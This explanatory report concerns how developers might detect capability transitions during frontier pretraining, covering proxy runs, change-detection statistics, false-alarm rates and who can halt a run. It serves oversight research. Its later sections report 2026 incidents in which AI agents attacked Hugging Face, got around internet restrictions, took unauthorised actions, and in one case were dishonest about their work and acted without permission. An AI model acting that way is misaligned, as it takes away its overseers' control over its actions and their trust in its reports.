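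Extrapolating to larger models is also risky. The same law would put the transition in a model with a trillion parameters at about 12 billion tokens, or step 800 of the hypothetical run. But if the model is a mixture of experts that uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, and the transition depends on that smaller count, it would come at 400 billion tokens, or about step 27,000. Two data points aren't enough to determine which count to use.

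### Changing the data

Adding relevant training data can sometimes make a small model go through a transition that it otherwise would not. Chan and colleagues' 163-million-parameter models did not learn to compare countries when trained on natural text, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences that stated correct comparisons.

| Share of artificial sentences | Phases observed | Correct method emerges |
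|---|---|---|
| 0% | frequency, position | never |
| 0.01% | frequency, position | never |
| 0.1% | frequency, short position phase, correct | about step 2,500 |
| 1% | frequency, correct | within 1,000 steps |

Each run took about two hours on four GPUs, so a developer could run hundreds of them. The experiments correctly predicted the order of phases in OLMo-2, but they can't be used to predict timing. At 0.1%, the small model began to learn the method after about 0.7 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model needed. As with a probe set, the developer also has to suspect beforehand that the model might learn the ability.

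The results also show how much a proxy's predictions depend on its data. Increasing the share of relevant text from 0.01% to 0.1% created a transition, and increasing it to 1% removed one of the phases before that transition. Mentioning all countries about equally often weakened the frequency phase and made the correct method emerge sooner.

Developers often change the mix of data during a run, as the K2 team and Ai2 did. A proxy has to go through the same change if it is to predict the effect. This is difficult if the proxy is much shorter than the main run. Suppose the main run adds mathematical text after 12 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. A proxy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens could switch at the same relative point, after 1.2 trillion, but it would then have seen only a tenth as much ordinary text. A full-length run of a smaller model avoids this mismatch. If the training team decides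 on a change midway, it would need to continue the proxies from their saved checkpoints with the new mix, preferably before it changes the main run.

### Differences between random seeds

Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can develop differently, though the difference in broad behaviour is tiny. Michaelov and colleagues found virtually identical patterns across seeds, but they averaged over tens of thousands of words, which hides differences in any one ability.

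*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines individual abilities in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. One ability was continuing a repeated pattern in the input. It appeared at very different times in different runs, and some runs of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten runs acquired it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

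The ability usually arrived abruptly between two checkpoints, together with a change in the model's attention patterns. To test whether the attention patterns were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from 16 attention heads in the checkpoint just after the change into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model then showed most of the ability, which is good evidence that a structural change caused the new behaviour, at least in these tasks. However, each main test used a single prompt, and the timing varied slightly between prompts, so the exact times are less meaningful than their spread.

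No developer will train its largest model ten times, so the frontier run is a single draw from such a distribution. If an ability arrives at very different points in ten small runs, no proxy can predict precisely when it will arrive in the large one. The spread may be narrower for some structures. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and they all acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

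### Forecasts from many small runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that an ability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size because the probability of acquiring it rises with size. In their experiments, models of the same size could split into two groups across seeds, one that performed well and one that did not. This split appeared at sizes well below the one at which most seeds succeeded. Random variation might therefore be useful to a developer, because a few lucky small runs could show an ability long before it became typical.

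A proxy that never shows a transition is therefore weaker evidence that the large run won't show one. If 5% of runs at a given size acquire the ability, a developer training ten of them has a 60% chance that none will acquire it, and would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance that at least one does. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

With trial runs at several sizes, the developer could extrapolate the success rate to larger ones. For example, if 1 run in 20 succeeds at 1 billion parameters and 4 in 20 at 2 billion, and the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount with each doubling, the success rate would be about 54% at 4 billion, 85% at 8 billion and 96% at 16 billion. The constant rise is an assumption, and 20 runs per size are too few to estimate it precisely, since 1 success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between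 about 0.1% and 25%. The method also fails below the size at which the split first appears, because adding seeds won't reveal an ability that none of the runs can acquire.

Developers could also use small runs to learn how long one structure usually precedes another, then watch for the first structure in the large run. Howe used previous-token heads, which form before induction heads, as the warning. In the 30 small transformers, when these heads formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs gained the copying ability. The median warning was 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of notice.

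Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and then on a different artificial language. The ability arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 runs of the first test and 9 of 10 runs of the second. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability's arrival. The ratio of the two arrival times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival. A rule based on this ratio passed a further test on all 5 new runs.

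A ratio could carry over to a larger model because a developer wouldn't need to know the absolute timing beforehand. If the ratio held for an ability that appears at 1 trillion tokens, the warning would come about 157 billion tokens earlier, or about 10,500 steps and 20 hours in the hypothetical run. That would be long enough to prepare an extra evaluation.

This is one researcher's preprint, and the experiments used small models and an ability whose precursor was already known. Public checkpoints of larger models show previous-token heads before copying, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the ratio. The choice of precursor also depends on the data. When Howe built a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another reason, they formed in all ten runs that could not develop the copying ability. Requiring a second sign as well avoided these false alarms.

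### What a proxy could give a monitor

The expected order of events is the most dependable information a developer could get from small trial runs. If position-based guessing normally comes before correct comparison, or previous-token heads before induction heads, then seeing the first event in the large run is a reason to measure more often. An unexpected order would be a reason to look closer, but not necessarily a sign of a fault, since large models can skip phases.

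Developers can roughly predict the timing of transitions that several small trial runs have already gone through. For induction heads, the evidence supports placing extra checkpoints across a wide stretch of the first 20 billion or so tokens, rather than around a single predicted step. For later abilities, a developer would need trial runs at three or more sizes before trusting a trend, and should treat the prediction as a range.

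The third possible benefit is a baseline curve for each statistic, which the developer could later use to set alarm thresholds. The K2 team's loss curves suggest that baselines can carry over between model sizes, but this is less clear for structural statistics. The local learning coefficient rises smoothly in the larger Pythia models, which hints at a common shape, but Urdshals and colleagues changed the sampler's settings with model size, so the levels may not be comparable.

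A proxy with 1% of the large model's active parameters, trained on all 15 trillion tokens, would use about 1% of the run's compute, or $390,000. On 1,000 chips it would take about eight days. Five seeds would cost nearly $2 million, but running four of them for only the first tenth of the tokens would reduce the total to about $550,000 and still show how much the early transitions vary. Developers already train proxies to choose their settings and could record structural statistics during the same runs, so some of this compute would serve both purposes. To compare the large run with its proxies later, they would mostly need to save more checkpoints and keep the random seeds, data order and optimiser records.

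## Turning a curve into an alarm

Even with a baseline from small runs, developers have to decide how far the large run's curve must move before it counts as a change. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, the process behind them may change at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change soon afterwards without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods, which engineers and scientists apply to power networks, earthquake sensors and epidemics.

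### The cumulative sum test

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading is far from normal. It ignores all earlier readings, so it is slow to notice a small change that lasts. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. It needs two probability distributions, *f*₀ for normal readings and *f*₁ for readings after a change, and it keeps a running total that starts at zero:

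*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ))).

Each reading raises the total if it is more likely after a change than in normal conditions, and lowers it if it is less likely, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a change would raise the average to 1. Each reading *x* then adds *x* − 0.5 to the total.

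| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off at the tenth reading, although no single value is remarkable. We can also use the total to estimate when the change began. It was last zero after the third reading, so the best estimate is the fourth.

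Two averages describe how well such a test works: the number of readings before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the delay between a real change and its alarm. Raising the threshold increases both. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too little to see in a plot. The test detected the shift 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but gave a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1. The 60-reading delay was shorter than expected, since a standard approximation puts the average near 250 readings if the total is at zero when the change comes. At that average, a monitor that takes 1,000 readings in a whole run would need about a quarter of the run to detect a shift that small.

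*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) recommends first choosing the tolerable time between false alarms, then setting the threshold to match and checking the resulting detection delay. Two methods are comparable only if their thresholds give the same time between false alarms.

### Fifty statistics at once

A developer would track many curves, since measuring one statistic in each layer could easily produce 50. Suppose it checks each curve 1,000 times during a run, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The run will produce, on average, 50 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 50 false alarms. If five real changes occur and the monitor catches 80% of them, only 4 of the 54 alarms, or about 7%, will be real.

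The 80% detection rate is optimistic. If a rule judges each reading alone, a 0.1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations, and the rule catches 80% of changes at the first reading only if they move the statistic by about 3.9 standard deviations. If a change moves it by only 1 standard deviation, this rule takes about 55 checks on average to detect it, while the cumulative sum test takes about 10 at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

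Raising the threshold is an efficient way to remove false alarms. The table assumes that changes shift a statistic by one standard deviation and that checks run every 1,000 steps, or about every two hours.

| Threshold | Checks before a false alarm, one statistic | False alarms per run, 50 statistics | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 420 | 6 checks (12 hours) |
| 5 | 940 | 53 | 10 checks (20 hours) |
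| 9 | 52,000 | 1 | 18 checks (36 hours) |

From the first row to the last, the delay triples and false alarms fall about 400-fold. If all five changes lasted long enough to be detected, five of every six alarms at the highest threshold would be real.

These figures assume that the shift lasts and that errors in successive readings are independent. Structural statistics may violate both assumptions. A statistic that jumps for two or three checks and then returns to its old level would never build up a total of 9. The 2RDM uses a sliding window, so neighbouring readings share most of their data. If each error persisted for four checks, one error of 1.75 standard deviations would add 4 × 1.25 = 5 to the total and set off the alarm at the middle threshold. Errors that large occur in about 4% of independent readings, so false alarms would come at least once every 100 checks or so, instead of once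 every 940.

The developer could also require statistics to agree before it acts. Suppose it groups the 50 statistics into 25 pairs and requires both members of a pair to exceed their limits at the same check. If each member independently detects 80% of real changes, the pair detects 64%, or 3.2 of the five.

| Rule | False alarms per run | Real changes caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
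| Any single statistic | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| Both of a pair, errors independent | 0.025 | 3.2 | 99% |
| Both of a pair, partner joins in 10% of false alarms | 2.5 | 3.2 | 56% |
| Both of a pair, partner joins in 50% of false alarms | 12.5 | 3.2 | 20% |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the last two rows correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.9. Such correlations are plausible when two statistics come from the same losses or weights, so an agreement rule should pair statistics from different sources.

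Howe's experiments include such a pair. Previous-token heads alone gave false alarms in one of the artificial languages, and an early sign in the model's behaviour briefly misfired in two of the ten runs that gained the copying ability. Requiring both signs at the same check still gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. Across the whole project, the right signal or combination of signals never fired in any of the 33 runs in which the ability could not form. That is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% per run. At that rate, a developer watching for 50 abilities would get four or five false alarms.

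### Innocent causes of a jump

Requiring agreement does not help when one event moves every statistic at once, and several routine events during pretraining can do that.

The learning-rate schedule affects both sharpness, as Kalra and colleagues found, and the fluctuations that the 2RDM measures. A developer knows the schedule beforehand, so they can divide out part of its effect or include statistics that respond weakly to it. Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of the weight change stayed in its healthy range when they varied the learning rate and batch size.

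When the training data mixture changes, readings will shift even on a fixed probe set, because the model changes in response to the new text. An alarm at this point may be correct but give engineers no new information. It could also hide a second change that matters more.

**Restarts.** At the K2 team's rate, a million-step run would have about 90 rollbacks. If each one set off a single alarm, rollbacks would cause more alarms than the 50 expected by chance.

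Engineers may switch number formats or install a new attention kernel during a run. Either change alters rounding errors, which some structural statistics are designed to detect and which can easily distort others. Measuring one saved checkpoint with both the old and new settings shows how much of a jump in a statistic comes from the measurement.

In Howe's grokking experiments, one statistic that needed no labelled answers appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning in validation. But in a confirmation test with a plan fixed in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs that could not generalise. Within individual runs, it had mostly been responding to changes Howe made to the training recipe to shift the timing of grokking.

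Developers can measure the effect of a planned change by saving a checkpoint just before it and training a copy for 500 steps without it. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the change. The copy would use 0.05% of the run's compute, about $20,000. This check is more informative than muting alarms after every planned change. Muting them for 10,000 steps after each of ten changes would leave 10% of the hypothetical run unmonitored, including the periods when new data is most likely to produce a new ability.

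### No healthy twin

The cumulative sum test needs a baseline of normal readings, but a frontier run happens once, so developers have no healthy copy of the run to compare it with. Other safety-critical fields have a substitute for that comparison. *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post that explains Hennick and Corlouer's method, gives the example of nuclear reactor vessels, whose steel becomes brittle under radiation. Engineers predict the damage from models of exposure, then monitor the vessel for departures from the prediction. No comparable theory predicts how a structural statistic should move during pretraining.

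A monitor can instead compare a run with its own recent past, but these statistics drift even in healthy training. One that rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per check will have moved a full standard deviation after 100 checks, and the test will flag that drift as a change. Updating the baseline regularly avoids this but makes the monitor miss slow changes.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an alarm that uses each run's own baseline and published the full trade-off. They trained small transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the correct answers for 100 fixed examples. They fitted a linear rule over a short window to describe how the spread of these probabilities changed. The alarm went off when the rule's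 error exceeded a multiple of the run's baseline.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms in other runs, of 12 | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | not given |

Under the loosest rule, 5 of the 16 alarms (31%) were real. Since 29% of the runs grokked, an alarm gave the researchers almost no information. Under the middle rule, 40% of alarms were real, but on another set of random seeds that rule gave almost no alarms and caught no grokking runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not calibrated.

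The length of the baseline period can matter as much as the threshold. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) set its alarms three standard deviations above the average over a baseline period at the start of each run. In a simple feed-forward network, the gradient norm alarm gave early warning of grokking in all 15 runs. It also went off in all five runs that could never generalise because their labels were random when the baseline was 2,500 steps, but in none of them when it was 5,000.

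A second statistic, based on the Fourier structure of the weights, triggered an alarm almost as soon as the baseline period ended, whether or not the network later generalised. Its apparent warning time was therefore just the time between the end of the baseline and grokking, which was 10,000 steps with the shortest baseline and 2,500 with the longest.

The paper tested 63 combinations of statistic, baseline and threshold on this network. Only one caught every transition early without a false alarm, and the paper rightly calls that result exploratory. A combination that gave false alarms in half of all runs would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving none in five runs, so about two of 63 such combinations would give none by chance.

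Thresholds from small runs can also fail when the training recipe changes, and a frontier run nearly always uses a different recipe from its predecessors. Of Howe's grokking forecasters, the one that controlled false alarms best gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs with a familiar recipe. That warning collapsed when the recipe changed, because the change disrupted the features that had been suppressing false alarms. A simpler signal still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that resembled a transition without having one.

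As a substitute for a twin, Howe proposes a library of small runs in which a particular ability cannot form, because the researchers have removed the training examples it needs or a necessary part of the architecture. The library would give a valid false-alarm rate for each named ability, but it would not cover abilities that nobody had thought to block.

A developer also could not work out the false-alarm rate from the large run alone. Even if a statistic gave no false alarms in 1,000 checks, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 50 statistics checked 1,000 times each would give about 150 false alarms.

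### Marking, detecting and warning

Researchers use "detection" for three different things. Retrospective detection dates a stage boundary after training has moved on, when later measurements are available. Prompt detection reports a change soon after it begins. Advance warning comes before the change, or at least before it shows in the model's behaviour. Xie and colleagues treat retrospective detection as a separate field from sequential detection, because access to later data makes the problem easier.

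Hoogland and colleagues' stage boundaries are retrospective, because nobody can recognise a pause in the LLC curve from its first reading. They are useful for choosing which checkpoints to study, but they are not evidence that the LLC could be used to raise an alarm during a run.

Hennick and Corlouer claim that their signal gives advance warning of second-order transitions. For first-order transitions, prompt detection is usually the most one can expect. Howe points out that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times or false-alarm rates in their preprint and do not compare their signal with simpler ones.

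Several other groups report advance warning of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked a measure of how much the order of two gradient updates matters. Of 13 runs on SCAN, a test of translating commands into actions, 12 grokked, and the measure rose beforehand in 11 of those. The lead time was 53% of the time to grokking at the fastest learning rate and 97% at the slowest. At the slowest rate, the signal therefore appeared after only 3% of the time to grokking, so it is little help in predicting when grokking will happen. The paper's formula for the lead time fits the data closely, but it needs the time of grokking as an input, which a forecaster does not have. Only one run failed to grok, so the experiment is also a weak test for false alarms.

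| Method | What the experiments showed | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLC plateaus (Hoogland and colleagues) | Retrospective boundaries in small transformers | No rate |
| 2RDM (Hennick and Corlouer) | Spikes near known transitions in four small settings | No rate |
| Entropy of weight changes (Huang and colleagues) | Advance warning of injected faults | Comparison with a healthy run |
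| Error of a linear rule (Wang and colleagues) | Advance warning of grokking | 6 of 12 runs |
| Gradient norm (*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*) | Advance warning of grokking | 0 of 5 runs, best of 63 combinations |
| Order of updates (*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*) | Advance warning of grokking | Only one run without grokking |
| Precursor heads, with a behavioural sign where needed (Howe) | Advance warning of copying ability | 0 of 33 runs |

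Howe provides the strongest evidence for advance warning, but only for one ability. Huang and colleagues' warnings concern failing runs, so they do not show that the same statistic would signal reorganisation in a healthy model.

None of these experiments measured a false-alarm rate on a run whose transitions were unknown. In every test that counted false alarms, the researchers knew which ability or failure to look for and treated any alarm in a run without it as false. In a frontier run, an unexplained alarm might be noise or a real change that nobody has identified.

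Researchers could measure part of this by planting transitions, as Chan and colleagues did with their artificial sentences about countries. A developer could add 20 harmless artificial skills to a mid-sized run at times unknown to the people watching the monitor. If the monitor caught 16 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 56% and 94%, and the test would also measure the delay. The remaining alarms would be harder to score, because researchers would have to investigate what had changed in the model before calling any of them false.

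## Who would act on an alarm and what they could do

An unexplained alarm is useful only if someone has the job of investigating it and the authority to change the run. Developers have assigned this responsibility for training faults and, since the summer of 2026, for dangerous behaviour by models in the later phases of training. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed several kinds of work in 2026, which provides some evidence of what it takes to interrupt such work. None of these rules or decisions depended on a statistic of a model's internal structure.

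### Who can stop a run

Training engineers can interrupt a run without asking anyone, and the K2 team automated its restarts. Engineers have no reason to object, because a rollback protects their own work. A structural alarm would often call for the same engineers to interrupt a run that looks healthy, so someone outside the team would need some authority over that decision.

OpenAI's procedure for dangerous behaviour is much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that its new tools alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and trigger an automatic pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a strict version of the rule, in which the process halts unless staff confirm that the alert was a false positive. The guidelines OpenAI published in late September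 seem milder. According to 卜's Chinese account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the run pauses if nobody responds to a priority alert before a deadline.

If a jump in the 2RDM set off a structural alarm, nobody could show within half an hour that the jump was harmless, so the strict rule would halt the run almost every time. Under the milder rule, an engineer could acknowledge the alarm and continue the run without finding out what it meant.

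The deadlines are short because OpenAI wrote them for agents. During reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks and may run code and try to reach other computers. A model in pretraining only predicts text, so staff could reasonably take days to investigate a structural alarm.

eWeek also reports that OpenAI's monitoring includes activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activations while it works. These are the closest thing to an internal signal in a system that can already halt a process at a frontier developer. But they look for signs of misbehaviour in what the model is doing at that moment, whereas a structural monitor looks for changes in the model over the course of training.

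OpenAI's documents also give roles to more senior people. The table combines the September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, with OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Person or body | Role |
|---|---|
| On-call staff | Respond to priority alerts before the deadline |
| Senior leader in charge of the run | Answers for the safety argument and for the response to incidents |
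| A different member of staff | Writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument |
| Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Can each veto the run |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees these decisions |

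Letting any one reviewer veto a run makes it easier to stop than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 10% chance of blocking the run over a harmless alarm, at least one will block it 27% of the time, and a majority will do so about 3% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger, the veto stops the run 88% of the time and a majority vote 50%. The veto is the better system when alarms are rare, but if a run produced 50 false alarms, the reviewers would mistakenly block it about 14 times.

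The vetoes do not cover pretraining. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning.

Other developers also give such decisions to senior bodies. As of 2025, under Google DeepMind's framework, response plans went to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council once a model reached an alert threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, high-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

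Under the published policies, a structural alarm would not be enough to trigger a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that the policies set conditions for halting development when a developer's safeguards are not enough to manage the risk. Developers judge whether safeguards are enough mainly by testing what a model can do, so a structural alarm would first have to lead to a capability evaluation.

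OpenAI's governance framework is a possible starting point. It allows for quick, light evaluations whenever the company has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A structural alarm could count as such a reason, but the framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, not models still in training.

### What stopped training in 2026

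Behaviour or security was the reason for every stop that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between July and November 2026.

| When | What the developer did | Phase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | Internal use | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| August | OpenAI paused RL on models intended for release for two weeks, and held its largest planned RL run until 28 August | RL | A security incident and early signs of a critical cyber capability |
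| By August | Anthropic paused some of its training environments | RL | Unauthorised actions by models during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Training with tools | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | After RL | Poor results on behavioural tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run until January | Before pretraining | No incident; a higher safety standard |

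The July case is the most encouraging for structural monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using the model saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This shows that a developer will hold back a model over a problem its tests missed, but staff noticed the problem by watching what the model did.

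OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company tightened its safeguards in August because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and because preliminary evidence indicated that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI used the hold on its largest run to conduct smaller training runs and evaluations, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The smaller runs therefore informed a decision about a large one, much as proxies would for a structural monitor.

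Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also reassigned its pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal job. Anthropic said the pause covered higher-risk RL environments and lasted several weeks.

OpenAI's statement about the September pause covered training, evaluation and everyday use with tools. Ordinary pretraining doesn't use tools, so the pause may not have affected it.

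thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model, the product of pretraining, for further RL. A fault in the base model would be harder to get rid of because every model built on it could inherit the fault, which is one of the better arguments for checking the base model carefully.

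Only Anthropic's November delay was explicitly about pretraining, and it came before the run had started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. But no internal measurement prompted the delay. Amodei says that no incident did either, and that the main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

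No developer appears to have publicly reported halting a pretraining run because of a structural statistic. Developers do halt runs because of loss spikes, but that is fault monitoring, and the aim is to resume training as soon as possible.

OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on capability, based on perplexity together with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models went past a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers can calculate it from the pretraining loss, because it equals e raised to the power of the loss in nats.

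This would make a training curve part of a formal decision, but perplexity depends heavily on the text used to measure it. When the K2 team changed its data mix, the loss jumped by enough to raise perplexity from 2.4 to 3.0, although the model had hardly changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also no better than the loss at revealing internal reorganisation.

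### Responses in order of cost

Developers have several options short of stopping. The table prices them for the hypothetical trillion-parameter run, at the same $2 per chip-hour as before.

| Response | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Save an extra checkpoint | 12 terabytes of storage |
| Inspect the probe examples that moved | $4,000 for a day of an engineer's time |
| Run capability evaluations early | $29,000 for 300 chips over two days, plus staff |
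| Hold internal use of the model | No idle chips, but lost work |
| Roll back 9,000 steps | $350,000 |
| Roll back and change the data | $350,000, plus work on the data |
| Halt the run | $480,000 a day |

The monitor should save the extra checkpoint automatically, because the run advances about 12,000 steps a day. It should also keep the last checkpoint from before the alarm, since an investigator needs both to see what changed.

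An engineer can then compare the model's losses on the probe set at the two checkpoints, starting with the examples in the top eigenvector if the 2RDM raised the alarm. An alarm from the LLC gives the engineer much less information.

The cost of early evaluation is harder to estimate. A half-trained model does not yet follow instructions well, so testers may have to train it further before they can see what it can do. The $29,000 figure does not include the cost of that extra training.

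Delaying internal use of a model would have little effect during pretraining, when few staff use it, but could give investigators time afterwards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60 days. Investigators could examine unexplained alarms during such a period without leaving chips idle. Rojas also reports that Anthropic limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

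Rolling back works less well against a new ability than against a fault. A loss spike may never recur if the run skips the batch that caused it. An ability that the model learns from its data will probably form again, perhaps at a different step, unless developers also change the data.

To change the data, the developer has to find the relevant text among trillions of tokens and remove enough of it. Chan and colleagues' small models did not learn to compare countries when relevant sentences were rare enough, which suggests that filtering can work. But the larger OLMo-2 models needed no added sentences to learn this, so a filter that works on a small proxy model could fail on the full-sized one. Fixing data is easier before a run starts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and assessing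 the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training.

### When halting is worth it

The price of halting depends on the size of the cluster. A developer with 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour would pay

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

for each day they stood idle, or about $67 million for two weeks and $200 million for six. The $2 rate is only an assumption for 2026 hardware, and the total rises or falls in proportion to it.

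These figures overstate the loss if the chips can do other work. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei said this would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining other models and moved on to later training, in which case it would have lost little from the delay. Outsiders can't easily check whether that happened.

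A pause can also put a developer behind its competitors, which chip prices don't reflect. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. InfoCom reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. A safety team would find it hard to justify such a delay with a statistic whose false-alarm rate is unknown.

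For most structural alarms in pretraining, a developer would do better to save a checkpoint and keep training while staff investigate. Pausing the hypothetical run for a one-day investigation costs $480,000 per alarm. Training through that day wastes the same amount only if the investigation ends in a rollback to the point of the alarm. If one alarm in 20 leads to such a rollback, the average waste is $24,000 per alarm.

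Many false alarms make pausing even less attractive. With 50 statistics and the middle threshold of the cumulative sum test, false alarms alone would pause the 81-day run for 53 days and cost about $25 million. At the highest threshold, one false alarm and five real ones would pause it for six days and cost $2.9 million.

This reasoning assumes that an unfinished model can do little harm while it trains. That assumption is fairly safe for a model that only predicts text on a secure cluster, though the model becomes more valuable to a thief as the run goes on. The assumption fails once the model starts RL and can take actions.

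The end of pretraining is therefore a sensible time for a mandatory check. The base model is finished, the chips are free for other work, and the model has not yet begun to use tools. Senior reviewers could block RL until staff had explained the serious alarms or run the relevant evaluations. OpenAI already wants a formal safety argument at this point, so the review would fit into an existing process.

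### What a structural signal could support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

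As 卜 describes the guidelines, the documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a restricted environment, and monitoring it live. If staff discover a new problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. 卜 reports that the company is still putting these rules into practice.

The principle could extend to pretraining. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise later work for concentrating on deployment. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on safe decisions throughout a plane's development, as well as tests, to consider it safe.

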